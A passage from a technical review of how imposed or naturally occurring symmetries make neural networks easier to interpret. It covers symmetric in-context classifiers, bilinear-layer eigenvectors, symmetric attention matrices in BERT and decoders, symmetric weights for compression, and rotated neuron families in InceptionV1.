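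The disordered weights of the ordinary network probably compute a slightly different function from the symmetric weights, with about the same accuracy. The paper suggests that an ordinary network could instead run a symmetric algorithm in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer, which would hide the structure without changing the function. There is less room for this here than the paper implies. Each layer adds its output to its input, and the query can't attend to itself, so no layer can rewrite the query's original features in new coordinates. Some weights are free to vary, such as those the last layer uses to update the features, because only the labels matter at that point.

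Work on other small networks gives reason to take the worry seriously. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms, single out one explanation. In a network small enough to list every candidate, incompatible explanations met the criteria at every stage. The same circuit (the part of the network that carries out the computation) had several interpretations, and several places in the network seemed to carry out the same algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts must make when extracting a circuit. The evidence did not hold up under these variations, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

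Imposing a symmetry reduces this freedom in the symmetric network. Each layer has only a few numbers, which leaves much less room for rival explanations, and anyone can check the recursion by running it. These are advantages over a typical circuit analysis. But the analyst chooses the symmetry, and that choice determines which network gets explained. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi et al., 2026) proves that, under an identifiability condition, a network that is symmetric overall must also be symmetric layer by layer. Nobody has shown that the transformers here meet this condition.

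A more direct test would be to compare the attention weights of the two networks layer by layer. Neither network would have to be made symmetric first, because an attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, and its value doesn't depend on the coordinates in which a network stores the tokens. If the ordinary network also shifted its attention from similar examples to examples of the same class, on the schedule that the recursion predicts, the claim that the two networks share an algorithm would be much stronger. If the patterns differed, the symmetric network would still be an accurate and readable classifier, but only a replacement for the original.

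### The rival account: gradient descent

The best-known hypothesis about in-context learning is that the layers imitate gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network. On this view, the prompt is a small training set, and each layer improves an implicit classifier by one step. Lutz and colleagues call this a "misleading abstraction" for their task because a gradient method adjusts a classifier while the data stay fixed, whereas their recursion moves the data.

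Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, defend the gradient view for a very similar task. They consider a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and so gives every class the same probability. One gradient step on the examples produces class scores for the query of

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each example votes for its own class, in proportion to its similarity to the query. If the inner product gives way to a similarity that falls off with distance, known as a kernel, and the step size may depend on the prompt, the scores become

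$$c \sum_i y_i\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_m \exp(\beta\, x_m \cdot x_{\text{query}})},$$

which a single softmax attention layer can compute. They then trained one-layer transformers and compared them with this formula, using the predictions, the sensitivity to the query and measures such as the loss on each prompt. They concluded that the trained networks do use the gradient solution.

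This formula is the same as the first update of the query's label in the recursion of Lutz and colleagues, with $\beta = \alpha$ and $c = \gamma'$, except that they subtract the average from the labels, which does not affect the output of the final softmax. After one layer, then, "a step of gradient descent" and "a step of label-aware clustering" describe the same calculation of the prediction. Similar behavioural tests supported both descriptions. They differ from the second layer on, when the recursion uses examples whose features and labels have already changed. Freezing the examples in a trained network and updating only the query would test how much this matters. If accuracy did not fall, the clustering of the examples would be incidental.

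Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, explain how a multi-layer transformer can classify from examples by gradient descent. They consider two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, multiply each example's features by its label to get $z_i = y_i x_i$, and add a token that holds the current classifier $\theta$. For the exponential loss $\sum_i \exp(-z_i \cdot \theta)$, dividing the gradient by the loss leaves an average of the $z_i$ with softmax weights, which is what an attention layer computes. They prove that $L$ layers can perform $L$ steps of this normalized gradient descent exactly, and that for separable data the result approaches the classifier with the widest margin as depth grows.

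In Zhang and Cao's construction, attention goes to the examples that the current classifier gets most wrong, whereas in Lutz and colleagues' recursion, the query attends to the examples most like it. One could observe this difference in a trained network. Zhang and Cao also prove that training reaches their solution, but under favourable conditions. The network learns from a teacher that performs one step of gradient descent, receives inputs in which features and labels are already multiplied together, and repeats a single trained layer. It learns the normalised version of the step even though the teacher uses the plain one. Their result shows that a softmax transformer can run gradient descent and can learn to do so from that teacher. Lutz and colleagues used only the query's correct class as the training target, so each result can hold for the network it describes.

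### Where the method applies

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that they studied synthetic tasks with explicit symmetries, and that their method is best suited to finding mechanisms that commute with permutations. They leave the search for symmetries in practical applications to future work, along with the mechanisms that layerwise symmetry does not capture well.

This network has no MLPs, and each one added would bring matrices that the two-line update doesn't describe. The random shuffling would still make sense, because an MLP that applies the same function to every hidden neuron can be made to commute with permutations. With multiple heads, a symmetry might exchange one head with another. The network's fixed coordinates may be the hardest feature to reproduce in a language model. Each token here consists of seven features and three label entries, so it is clear which coordinates to permute.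 A language model converts words into vectors with a learned table, and no one knows in advance how reordering the features or renaming the classes of a problem written in words would change those vectors.

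## Symmetric matrices inside bilinear layers and attention

The random permutations of Lutz and colleagues require known coordinates, which are not available in a language model. Requiring a weight matrix to equal its own transpose, $M = M^\top$, avoids this problem. When a matrix combines two vectors into one number, $x^\top M y$, this constraint means that swapping the vectors leaves the number unchanged, which is invariance under a two-member group made up of the swap and the identity. The constraint doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because substituting $x = Ax'$ and $y = Ay'$ turns $M$ into $A^\top M A$, which is symmetric whenever $M$ is.

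A symmetry constraint can change the behaviour of attention but not of a bilinear layer. A bilinear layer combines a vector with itself, so replacing the matrix with its symmetric part leaves the output unchanged. Attention usually combines vectors from two different tokens, and a symmetric matrix gives the same score to token A attending to token B as to B attending to A.

### Why symmetry is free in a bilinear layer

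Most current language models use gated MLPs. A gated MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, $W$ and $V$, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and applies a third matrix $P$. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

$$\text{output}(x) = P\,\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big),$$

where $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product. If $w$ and $v$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to one hidden neuron, the neuron computes $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top (w v^\top) x$. An analyst who wants to explain one output, such as the score for the digit 5, can add up the matrices $wv^\top$ of all the neurons, each weighted by its effect on that output. The output is then $x^\top B x$ for a single matrix $B$, the interaction matrix.

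Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (B + B^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $T = (B - B^\top)/2$, for which $T^\top = -T$. The number $x^\top T x$ equals its own transpose, which is $-x^\top T x$, so it must be zero. Only $S$ affects the output. For example, take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $x = (1, 1)$, the output is the sum of the entries, which is $1 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 7$ for $B$ and $1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$ for $S$. For a general input, both matrices give $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$, because the two off-diagonal entries affect the output only through their sum, which is 4 in both matrices.

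Moving weight from one of these entries to the other is therefore a parameter symmetry of the interaction matrix, and symmetrising removes it. The behavioural agreement is exact. The outputs are equal, and so are the sensitivities, because the gradient of $x^\top B x$ is $(B + B^\top)x = 2Sx$. The symmetric matrix is also identifiable. Writing $q(x)$ for the output, one can recover it from

$$x^\top S y = \tfrac12\big(q(x+y) - q(x) - q(y)\big),$$

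so two bilinear layers that compute the same function have the same $S$ for every output, however different their $W$ and $V$ may look.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output splits into separate terms:

$$x^\top S x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term measures how well the input matches a single pattern, squares the match and adds or subtracts it. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 3.56 and −0.56, with eigenvectors $(0.62, 0.79)$ and $(0.79, -0.62)$. On the input $(1,1)$ they contribute 7.02 and −0.02. Dropping the second term would barely change the output for this input but would change it a great deal for an input along the second eigenvector, so an analyst who drops small terms has to check the result on real data.

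Setting $W = V$ would be a different constraint, because each neuron could then only compute a square. Even that has a moderate price, since

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \tfrac14\big((w+v)\cdot x\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big((w-v)\cdot x\big)^2.$$

Two squaring neurons with opposite output weights can replace one ordinary bilinear neuron, so doubling the width is enough.

### Reading image classifiers from their eigenvectors

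Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced the eigenvector method. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested the method more widely. Its simplest networks had one bilinear layer and classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

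For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues had a noticeable size. The leading eigenvectors, drawn as images, resembled pen strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. Those with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret but generally matched shapes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. On the clothing images, the eigenvectors matched edges, including the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

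The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on model size. Lim and colleagues found less agreement when they removed parameter symmetries from ordinary networks, whose separately trained weights remained far apart. The two measurements are not equivalent, though, because Pearce and colleagues compared the most important directions for each output, not all the weights.

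The images were much less clear in networks that had overfitted. Without noise added to the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, and adding noise made them look more like digits. Pearce and colleagues are inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. Their main text associates more noise with fewer important eigenvectors, but their appendix reports that noise increases the number and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it. The exact decomposition is available for any bilinear layer, but whether a person can recognise the patterns depends on training.

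Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to predict errors. From the weights alone, they constructed faint patterns that should make the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. Adding these patterns to test images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same pixels in random order. For a network trained without noise, they also built a pattern by hand using only the rarely active pixels at the edge of the image, and it too caused misclassifications. These results are strong evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network computes, because the researchers used them to predict its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

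Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from Stephen Casper, who had trained an image classifier with a secret labelling rule and challenged interpretability researchers to recover the rule from the network. An image counted as "true" if it closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on Casper's original architecture, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. A single large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the target picture. The network squares the match between an image and this eigenvector, so the negative also counts. They recovered the labelling rule but did not show how the original network had computed it.

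### Interactions in language models

An image classifier has one output to explain per class, but inside a language model, the analyst must first find which outputs to explain. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for this, which are auxiliary networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one concept.

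In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one feature becomes active after words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words. In effect, it turns "not bad" into something good. Its interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, as one would expect if the feature multiplied two quantities. If $n$ measures the presence of negation and $s$ that of negative sentiment, then $ns = \tfrac14(n+s)^2 - \tfrac14(n-s)^2$. When either is absent, the two squares cancel, and when both are present, the first is larger. The two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on the inputs where the feature was active.

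Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also surveyed many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and two eigenvectors raised it above 0.75 for most features. Correlations on other inputs were generally lower.

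The figures also depend on the dictionary. Training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights did not change, so the simplicity comes partly from the features the autoencoder learned from data. Only the step from input features to output features comes from the weights alone. The follow-up *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* makes the autoencoder itself bilinear.

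 That paper (2026) extends the idea from the model to the tool that analysts use on it.

### The price of a bilinear layer

Symmetrising the interaction matrix leaves a bilinear layer's output unchanged, but using bilinear layers means removing the nonlinear function from the model's MLPs, which can worsen performance. Pearce and colleagues measured this effect on models with about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU (a gated layer that uses ReLU) and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. The bilinear model's perplexity was about 1.6% higher than the SwiGLU model's, and SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336, in the same order. This near-tie depends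 on how fast each layer runs, and Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change it.

They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its gate computes $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ this becomes $z/2$, which is linear, so lowering $\beta$ to 0 makes the layer bilinear. They did this over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long with its gate intact, which is roughly 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

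The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls the need to train from scratch the main practical obstacle, because deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function. The TinyLlama experiment suggests that converting an existing model takes less compute, at least at that size. But conversion changes the weights, so the eigenvectors explain the converted model, not the original.

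### How symmetry removes direction from attention

An attention head scores a pair of tokens with $x^\top M y$, where $M$ is its QK matrix, $x$ is the attending token and $y$ is the token it may attend to. The antisymmetric part no longer cancels, because $x$ and $y$ differ. With the same matrix as before, let token A be $(1, 0)$ and token B be $(0, 1)$. A's score for B is 4 and B's score for A is 0. Symmetrising the matrix makes both scores 2.

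The attention weights also change. If these are the only two tokens and the usual scaling of the scores is left out, A originally gives 95% of its attention to B, while B gives 12% of its attention to A. With the symmetric matrix, the figures are 73% and 50%. They still differ because the softmax also includes each token's score for itself, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A symmetric QK matrix therefore still allows one-sided attention, but a head can produce it only indirectly.

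The meaning of a sentence often depends on the direction of the relation between its words. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric matrix of word associations records that the words occur together but not which one flooded the other. In a transformer, the tokens also carry information about their positions, which helps, but the symmetry constraint applies to that information too. For a head to attend to the previous word and not the next one, the score from word 5 to word 4 must be higher than the score from word 5 to word 6. By symmetry, the score from word 5 to word 6 equals the score from word 6 to word 5, so the scores for the previous word must fall at every step through the text.

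Decoders, the models that generate text, let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so they never score the same pair in both directions. Symmetry still limits them, because a symmetric head gives two words the same score whichever comes first, unless their positions affect the score. Many recent decoders use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and each key by angles proportional to its position, so the rotation between them depends on the distance between their tokens. This relative rotation makes the score directional even when the query and key matrices are equal.

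### Equal queries and keys are a stronger constraint

The usual way to make the QK matrix symmetric is to use one matrix for both queries and keys. As *NoiseFormer* (2026), a later proposal for symmetric attention, writes out, $M$ then becomes $W^Q (W^Q)^\top$. This constrains more than symmetry alone, because

$$x^\top W^Q (W^Q)^\top x = \big|(W^Q)^\top x\big|^2 \ge 0.$$

When queries and keys are equal, no token can have a negative score for itself, and no eigenvalue of $M$ can be negative. Equal queries and keys therefore cannot produce the symmetric matrix in the example, which has the eigenvalue −0.56. With self-scores of 1 and 2, they would limit the score between the two tokens to at most $\sqrt{1 \times 2} \approx 1.41$, but in the example it is 2.

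O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined the symmetric parts of the QK matrices in all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models. If a head's queries and keys have $n$ entries each, the symmetric part had exactly $2n$ nonzero eigenvalues, and exactly half of them were negative. In GPT-2, where $n = 64$, that means 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. The identity used for bilinear neurons explains the pattern. Writing $Qx$ and $Kx$ for a token's query and key,

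$$Qx \cdot Kx = \tfrac14 |Qx + Kx|^2 - \tfrac14 |Qx - Kx|^2,$$

which is a sum of $n$ squares minus another sum of $n$ squares. Setting $Q = K$ removes the second sum.

O'Desky proves that the equal split between positive and negative eigenvalues holds for almost any query and key matrices, including random ones, as long as $n$ is at most half the length of the token vectors, so the split is not evidence that training favours negative eigenvalues. Because of this split, equal queries and keys cannot reproduce the symmetric part of a typical head. Whether the model needs the negative eigenvalues depends on their size, which training determines. O'Desky found heads in which the positive eigenvalues were typically larger, heads in which the negative ones were, and heads with a balanced spectrum, but has not yet connected these types to what the heads do.

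Researchers can analyse a trained QK matrix without a symmetry constraint by splitting it into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and studying the eigenvectors of the symmetric part. A positive eigenvalue means that two tokens sharing a pattern raise each other's scores, and a negative one means that they lower them. An explanation of a bilinear layer can leave out the antisymmetric part, but an explanation of attention has to include it because it also affects the scores.

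### Training encoders with symmetric attention

Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models*, tested the constraint on BERT, an encoder, which means that each token can attend to the whole text. BERT learns by filling in missing words. They trained three versions at two sizes: ordinary attention, attention with equal queries and keys, and a "pairwise" version with the QK matrix $W^Q R\,(W^Q)^\top$, where $R$ is a small matrix that training can choose freely. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The task columns below are for the larger model, with about 110 million parameters:

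| Attention | Small model, average | Larger model, average | Grammaticality | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Duplicate questions | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.72 | 78.74 | 44.35 | 85.30 | 88.86 | 59.42 |
| Equal queries and keys | 69.61 | 74.82 | 35.22 | 78.36 | 87.70 | 53.43 |
| Pairwise | 73.38 | 79.36 | 46.91 | 87.83 | 88.89 | 60.58 |

Making queries and keys equal lowers scores by 3 to 4 points on average, far more than the variation between fine-tuning runs. The 79.36 that the abstract attributes to a "symmetric" mechanism is the score of the pairwise version, whose $R$ need not be symmetric. In that version, queries and keys use the same features, but the head can still treat them differently. Courtois and colleagues conclude that "symmetry is not a desired property" of attention scores. The pairwise version scores 0.6 points higher than ordinary attention,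 but that is about as large as the variation between runs, so I would not take it as strong evidence of an improvement.

Courtois and colleagues attribute the drop to asymmetric relationships that the model could no longer represent. The individual tasks fit this explanation only partly. Grammaticality suffered most, and entailment, a directional task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, lost 6 points. But paraphrase detection lost 7, even though the order of the two sentences doesn't matter, and the small model gained slightly on entailment. The experiment also can't separate the loss of direction from the loss of negative eigenvalues, because equal queries and keys remove both. Testing a symmetric $R$, whose eigenvalues may have either sign, would have separated them.

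The constrained model learned faster at first. At the larger size, the ordinary model's loss stayed on a plateau until step 25,000, compared with step 13,500 for the model with equal queries and keys and step 12,000 for the pairwise version. The ordinary and pairwise models eventually reached the same loss, while the model with equal queries and keys stayed about 0.1 higher.

### Symmetry as a starting point

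Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, offer an explanation for why encoders in particular might benefit from some symmetry. When token $j$ helps predict token $i$, training changes the QK matrix by a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$. An encoder also uses token $i$ to predict token $j$, which adds a multiple of the transpose, $x_j x_i^\top$. Saponati and colleagues argue that the two multiples are approximately equal, so the sum of the changes is nearly symmetric. A decoder predicts only later tokens from earlier ones, so it makes only one of the two changes.

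To check this in trained models, they compared the sizes of the symmetric and antisymmetric parts. Their score is meant to be 1 for a symmetric matrix, 0 for a random one and −1 for an antisymmetric one. The formula as printed has an extra factor of 2 and would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2, so the absolute values are uncertain, but this doesn't affect comparisons between models. Among encoders, the median score across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.49 for RoBERTa-base and 0.72 for ALBERT-base. Among decoders, it was 0.15 for GPT-2, 0.12 for LLaMA 2 7B, and 0.00 for both LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

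The difference is clear for the older models. ModernBERT-base, a newer encoder, scores only 0.18, about the same as GPT-2 medium at 0.17, so the training task is probably not the only cause. Position encoding may be another, since ModernBERT uses rotary encoding, as LLaMA and Mistral do. Saponati and colleagues also computed one matrix per layer by summing its heads' matrices. A layer can therefore be perfectly symmetric even when each head is directional, for example if it has two heads with matrices $M$ and $M^\top$.

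They then trained encoders whose query and key matrices were equal at the start but free to change:

| Encoder and training data | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
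| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The last column shows how much earlier the model with a symmetric start reached the final loss of the model with an ordinary start. The benefit was large for shallow models and smaller for deep ones. During training, the matrices lost some of their symmetry but remained more symmetric than those with an ordinary start. Together with the results of Courtois and colleagues, this suggests that setting queries and keys equal works well as an initialization for encoders but poorly as a permanent constraint.

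The cause of the faster training is less certain. Courtois and colleagues point out that a shared matrix receives two gradients per step, which resembles a higher learning rate. That can't explain the results of Saponati and colleagues, whose matrices were separate once training began. But a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose is, on average, a multiple of the identity, so every token begins by attending to itself and to tokens like it. This preference for similar tokens, rather than symmetry itself, may speed up training. Neither group tested decoders with symmetric attention or checked whether the symmetric models were easier to interpret.

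### Symmetric weights for compression

The constraint $W = W^\top$ was used to make networks smaller before it was used for interpretability. *Exploring Weight Symmetry in Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2018) applied it to ordinary layers, where $W$ maps an input vector to an output vector. A symmetric $N \times N$ matrix has $N(N+1)/2$ free parameters, a little over half of $N^2$. In these layers, the symmetry depends on the choice of coordinates, because reordering only the output neurons destroys it, and it does not correspond to any symmetry of the task.

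The researchers compared several ways to impose symmetry on a small image classifier, whose error on CIFAR-10 was 8.49% without the constraint. Learning the upper triangle and copying it to the lower one gave 8.84%, and learning a full matrix and averaging it with its transpose gave 8.83%. A penalty on the difference between $W$ and $W^\top$ did slightly better, at 8.61%. Learning the factors of $W = LDL^\top$, with $L$ triangular and $D$ diagonal, gave 9.15%. Learning eigenvectors and eigenvalues was the worst of these, at 10.23%, perhaps because they did not keep the eigenvectors perpendicular.

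Larger networks lost less accuracy. On ImageNet, a much bigger image dataset, the constraint reduced ResNet-101 from 44.7 to 34.0 million parameters and raised its error from 22.14% to 22.36%. The error rose from 23.50% to 23.98% for ResNet-50, and from 28.18% to 30.57% for the compact MobileNet. In the two ResNets, each symmetric layer sat between unconstrained ones, which could perform some of the rotations that a symmetric matrix cannot. Results for recurrent language models were mixed. With 1,500 neurons per layer, the constraint lowered test perplexity from 77.95 to 75.69 on the Penn Treebank dataset but raised it from 90.92 to 91.97 on WikiText-2.

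Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that symmetric networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but their theorem is false because it allows only as many hidden neurons as inputs. With one input, the network is a single neuron, $\alpha\,\sigma(wx)$, which for the usual S-shaped $\sigma$ can only rise or only fall, so it can't approximate $x(1-x)$, which rises and then falls. The proof wrongly treats the set of such networks as closed under addition, when adding two of them generally requires more neurons.

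A wider network repairs the result. Take any network with $n$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons, whose first layer is the matrix $C$. Append $m$ zeros to the input and use the symmetric matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & C^\top \\ C & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ Cx \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the output layer ignores the first $n$ neurons, the symmetric network computes exactly the same function as the original. So symmetry does not limit what a sufficiently wide network can express, although the padded matrix has more free parameters than $C$.

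Hu and colleagues did not study whether the symmetric weights were easier to interpret, and there is little reason to expect that they would be. In a bilinear layer, the eigenvectors are useful because the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each eigenvector. In an ordinary layer, the nonlinear function acts on individual neurons and mixes the eigenvectors, so a symmetric $W$ has fewer numbers to inspect but does not split the output in a comparable way.

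## Neurons that appear in rotated copies in image classifiers

Image classifiers develop some symmetry through ordinary training, whereas in most of the cases so far researchers imposed it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this in InceptionV1, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. Many of its neurons detect the same thing at different angles, and the weights between such neurons repeat. If networks learn this structure anyway, building it in should reduce accuracy only slightly and would save an analyst the work of finding it. Researchers have since built symmetric vision models that are accurate and need little compute, but whether they are easier to interpret is still unknown.

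### How to recognise a family of neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that detects an edge in one corner therefore detects it in the others. Engineers designed this translation symmetry into the network, but not the families of rotated neurons that Olah and colleagues describe.

Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. Ten neurons in the layer called mixed3b respond to curves, each at its own angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in the layer before it that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Other families vary in scale or hue, and some vary in two ways at once. For example, a colour contrast detector responds to one hue on its left and the opposite hue on its right, so rotating it by 180° has the same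 effect as swapping the hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become more common. This fits the training photographs, which show dogs facing both ways but rarely upside down.

To test whether several neurons are rotated copies of each other, researchers rotate images that activate one of them and see whether the others respond in turn. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this for the ten curve neurons. Each neuron's response was bell-shaped around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped responding, another started. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten responses to image $x$ at one position. If the preferred angles were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36° around that position would move every response one place along the list, which is equivariance under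 a group of ten rotations.

### A curve circuit with repeating weights

Olah and colleagues show how the weights repeat using four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90° apart. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of the 16 pairs, with one weight for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. *Zoom In*, an earlier article in the same series, reports that when two detectors have the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The later detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the detectors have opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the later detector's response.

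The later detector at 90° repeats this arrangement with everything rotated: the arc within each grid turns by 90°, and each early detector gives up its role to the next one round. Olah and colleagues write the rule as

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two neurons, including their positions, and $T$ rotates both.

If the rule held exactly, each grid would depend only on the angle between its two detectors, apart from the grid's own rotation. Four grids would then determine all 16, reducing 400 weights to 100. Because a curve is its own mirror image, the grid for a difference of +90° would also have to be the reflection of the grid for −90°, and the grids for 0° and 180° would have to be symmetric, with 15 free weights each. That would leave $25 + 15 + 15 = 55$ free weights. For all ten detectors in each layer, 100 grids would reduce to ten, although a square grid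 can't rotate by exactly 36°.

These counts show how much a perfect symmetry would save. Olah and colleagues do not report how closely the trained weights follow the rule, and they chose these four detectors because they have clean weights and even spacing. The grids also simplify the network, since each one multiplies out two successive steps and ignores the ReLU between them.

The same idea explains how the network builds invariance. To detect a purple centre on a green background, the network combines green-purple contrast detectors at all angles, using the transpose of the weight pattern that creates rotated copies. *Zoom In* describes a longer example in which, over three layers, one pathway detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects those facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and both then excite a neuron that responds to heads facing either way.

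The researchers also tested their understanding of the curve neurons by rebuilding the mechanism. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they set the weights of a small network by hand, using what they had learned from the trained one. The hand-built network's neurons approximated the originals on drawn curves across a range of angles and radii. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures of weights, although it concerns only one family of neurons in one network.

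### Missing copies and families that do not form a group

The ten curve detectors are not evenly spaced. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles that the neurons cover. The gaps are partly explained by other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles and help fill them. Individual neurons are also less regular than the bell shapes suggest, because a tiny change in the angle or radius of a drawn curve can alter the response dramatically.

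Some of the gaps in the family may come from studying neurons individually. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool that Pearce and colleagues used on language models, and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. Each corresponds to a combination of neurons, so nobody could have found it by inspecting one neuron at a time. The symmetry is therefore more complete in the network's activations than in its individual neurons.

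InceptionV1 also has families that do not form a mathematical group, such as dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, and versions of another feature for humans and dogs. No simple image transformation turns a human into a dog, and repeatedly lengthening a snout soon leads outside the family. Olah and colleagues still call these cases equivariance, but acknowledge that they don't fit the group-theory definition. They also warn that one copy may have slightly different connections from the rest, so an analyst who studies one neuron and generalises to the family could miss an exception.

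They expected that building symmetry into the architecture would help with these problems, especially the slow search through neurons for families. With convolution, analysts already avoid having to study tens of thousands of translated copies of each feature. They suggested that the right equivariant architecture might reduce the complexity of the early layers by another order of magnitude.

As a first test, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant. It learned recognisable counterparts of several natural families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. They count this as a successful prediction, and it suggests that the families they had identified were real. But they didn't try to tune the network, and its accuracy was "abysmal", so the experiment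 could not show whether a symmetric model can replace an ordinary one. They also didn't report whether its circuits were easier to follow.

### Splitting a layer into blocks

Later researchers built symmetries into vision transformers, mainly to make them more efficient. These transformers cut an image into square patches and process them as tokens. Earlier equivariant image networks had fewer free weights than ordinary ones but needed more computation per weight, because they used each weight in several calculations. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, removed this disadvantage for horizontal mirroring by changing coordinates.

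Suppose that one neuron, $l$, detects snouts pointing left and another, $r$, detects snouts pointing right. Mirroring the image swaps their values. A layer that respects the swap must have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} l' \\ r' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ q & p \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} l \\ r \end{pmatrix},$$

which has two free weights but takes four multiplications. Now describe the same two values by their sum $s = l + r$ and their difference $d = l - r$. Mirroring leaves $s$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $d$. The layer becomes

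$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ d' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} p+q & 0 \\ 0 & p-q \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ d \end{pmatrix}.$$

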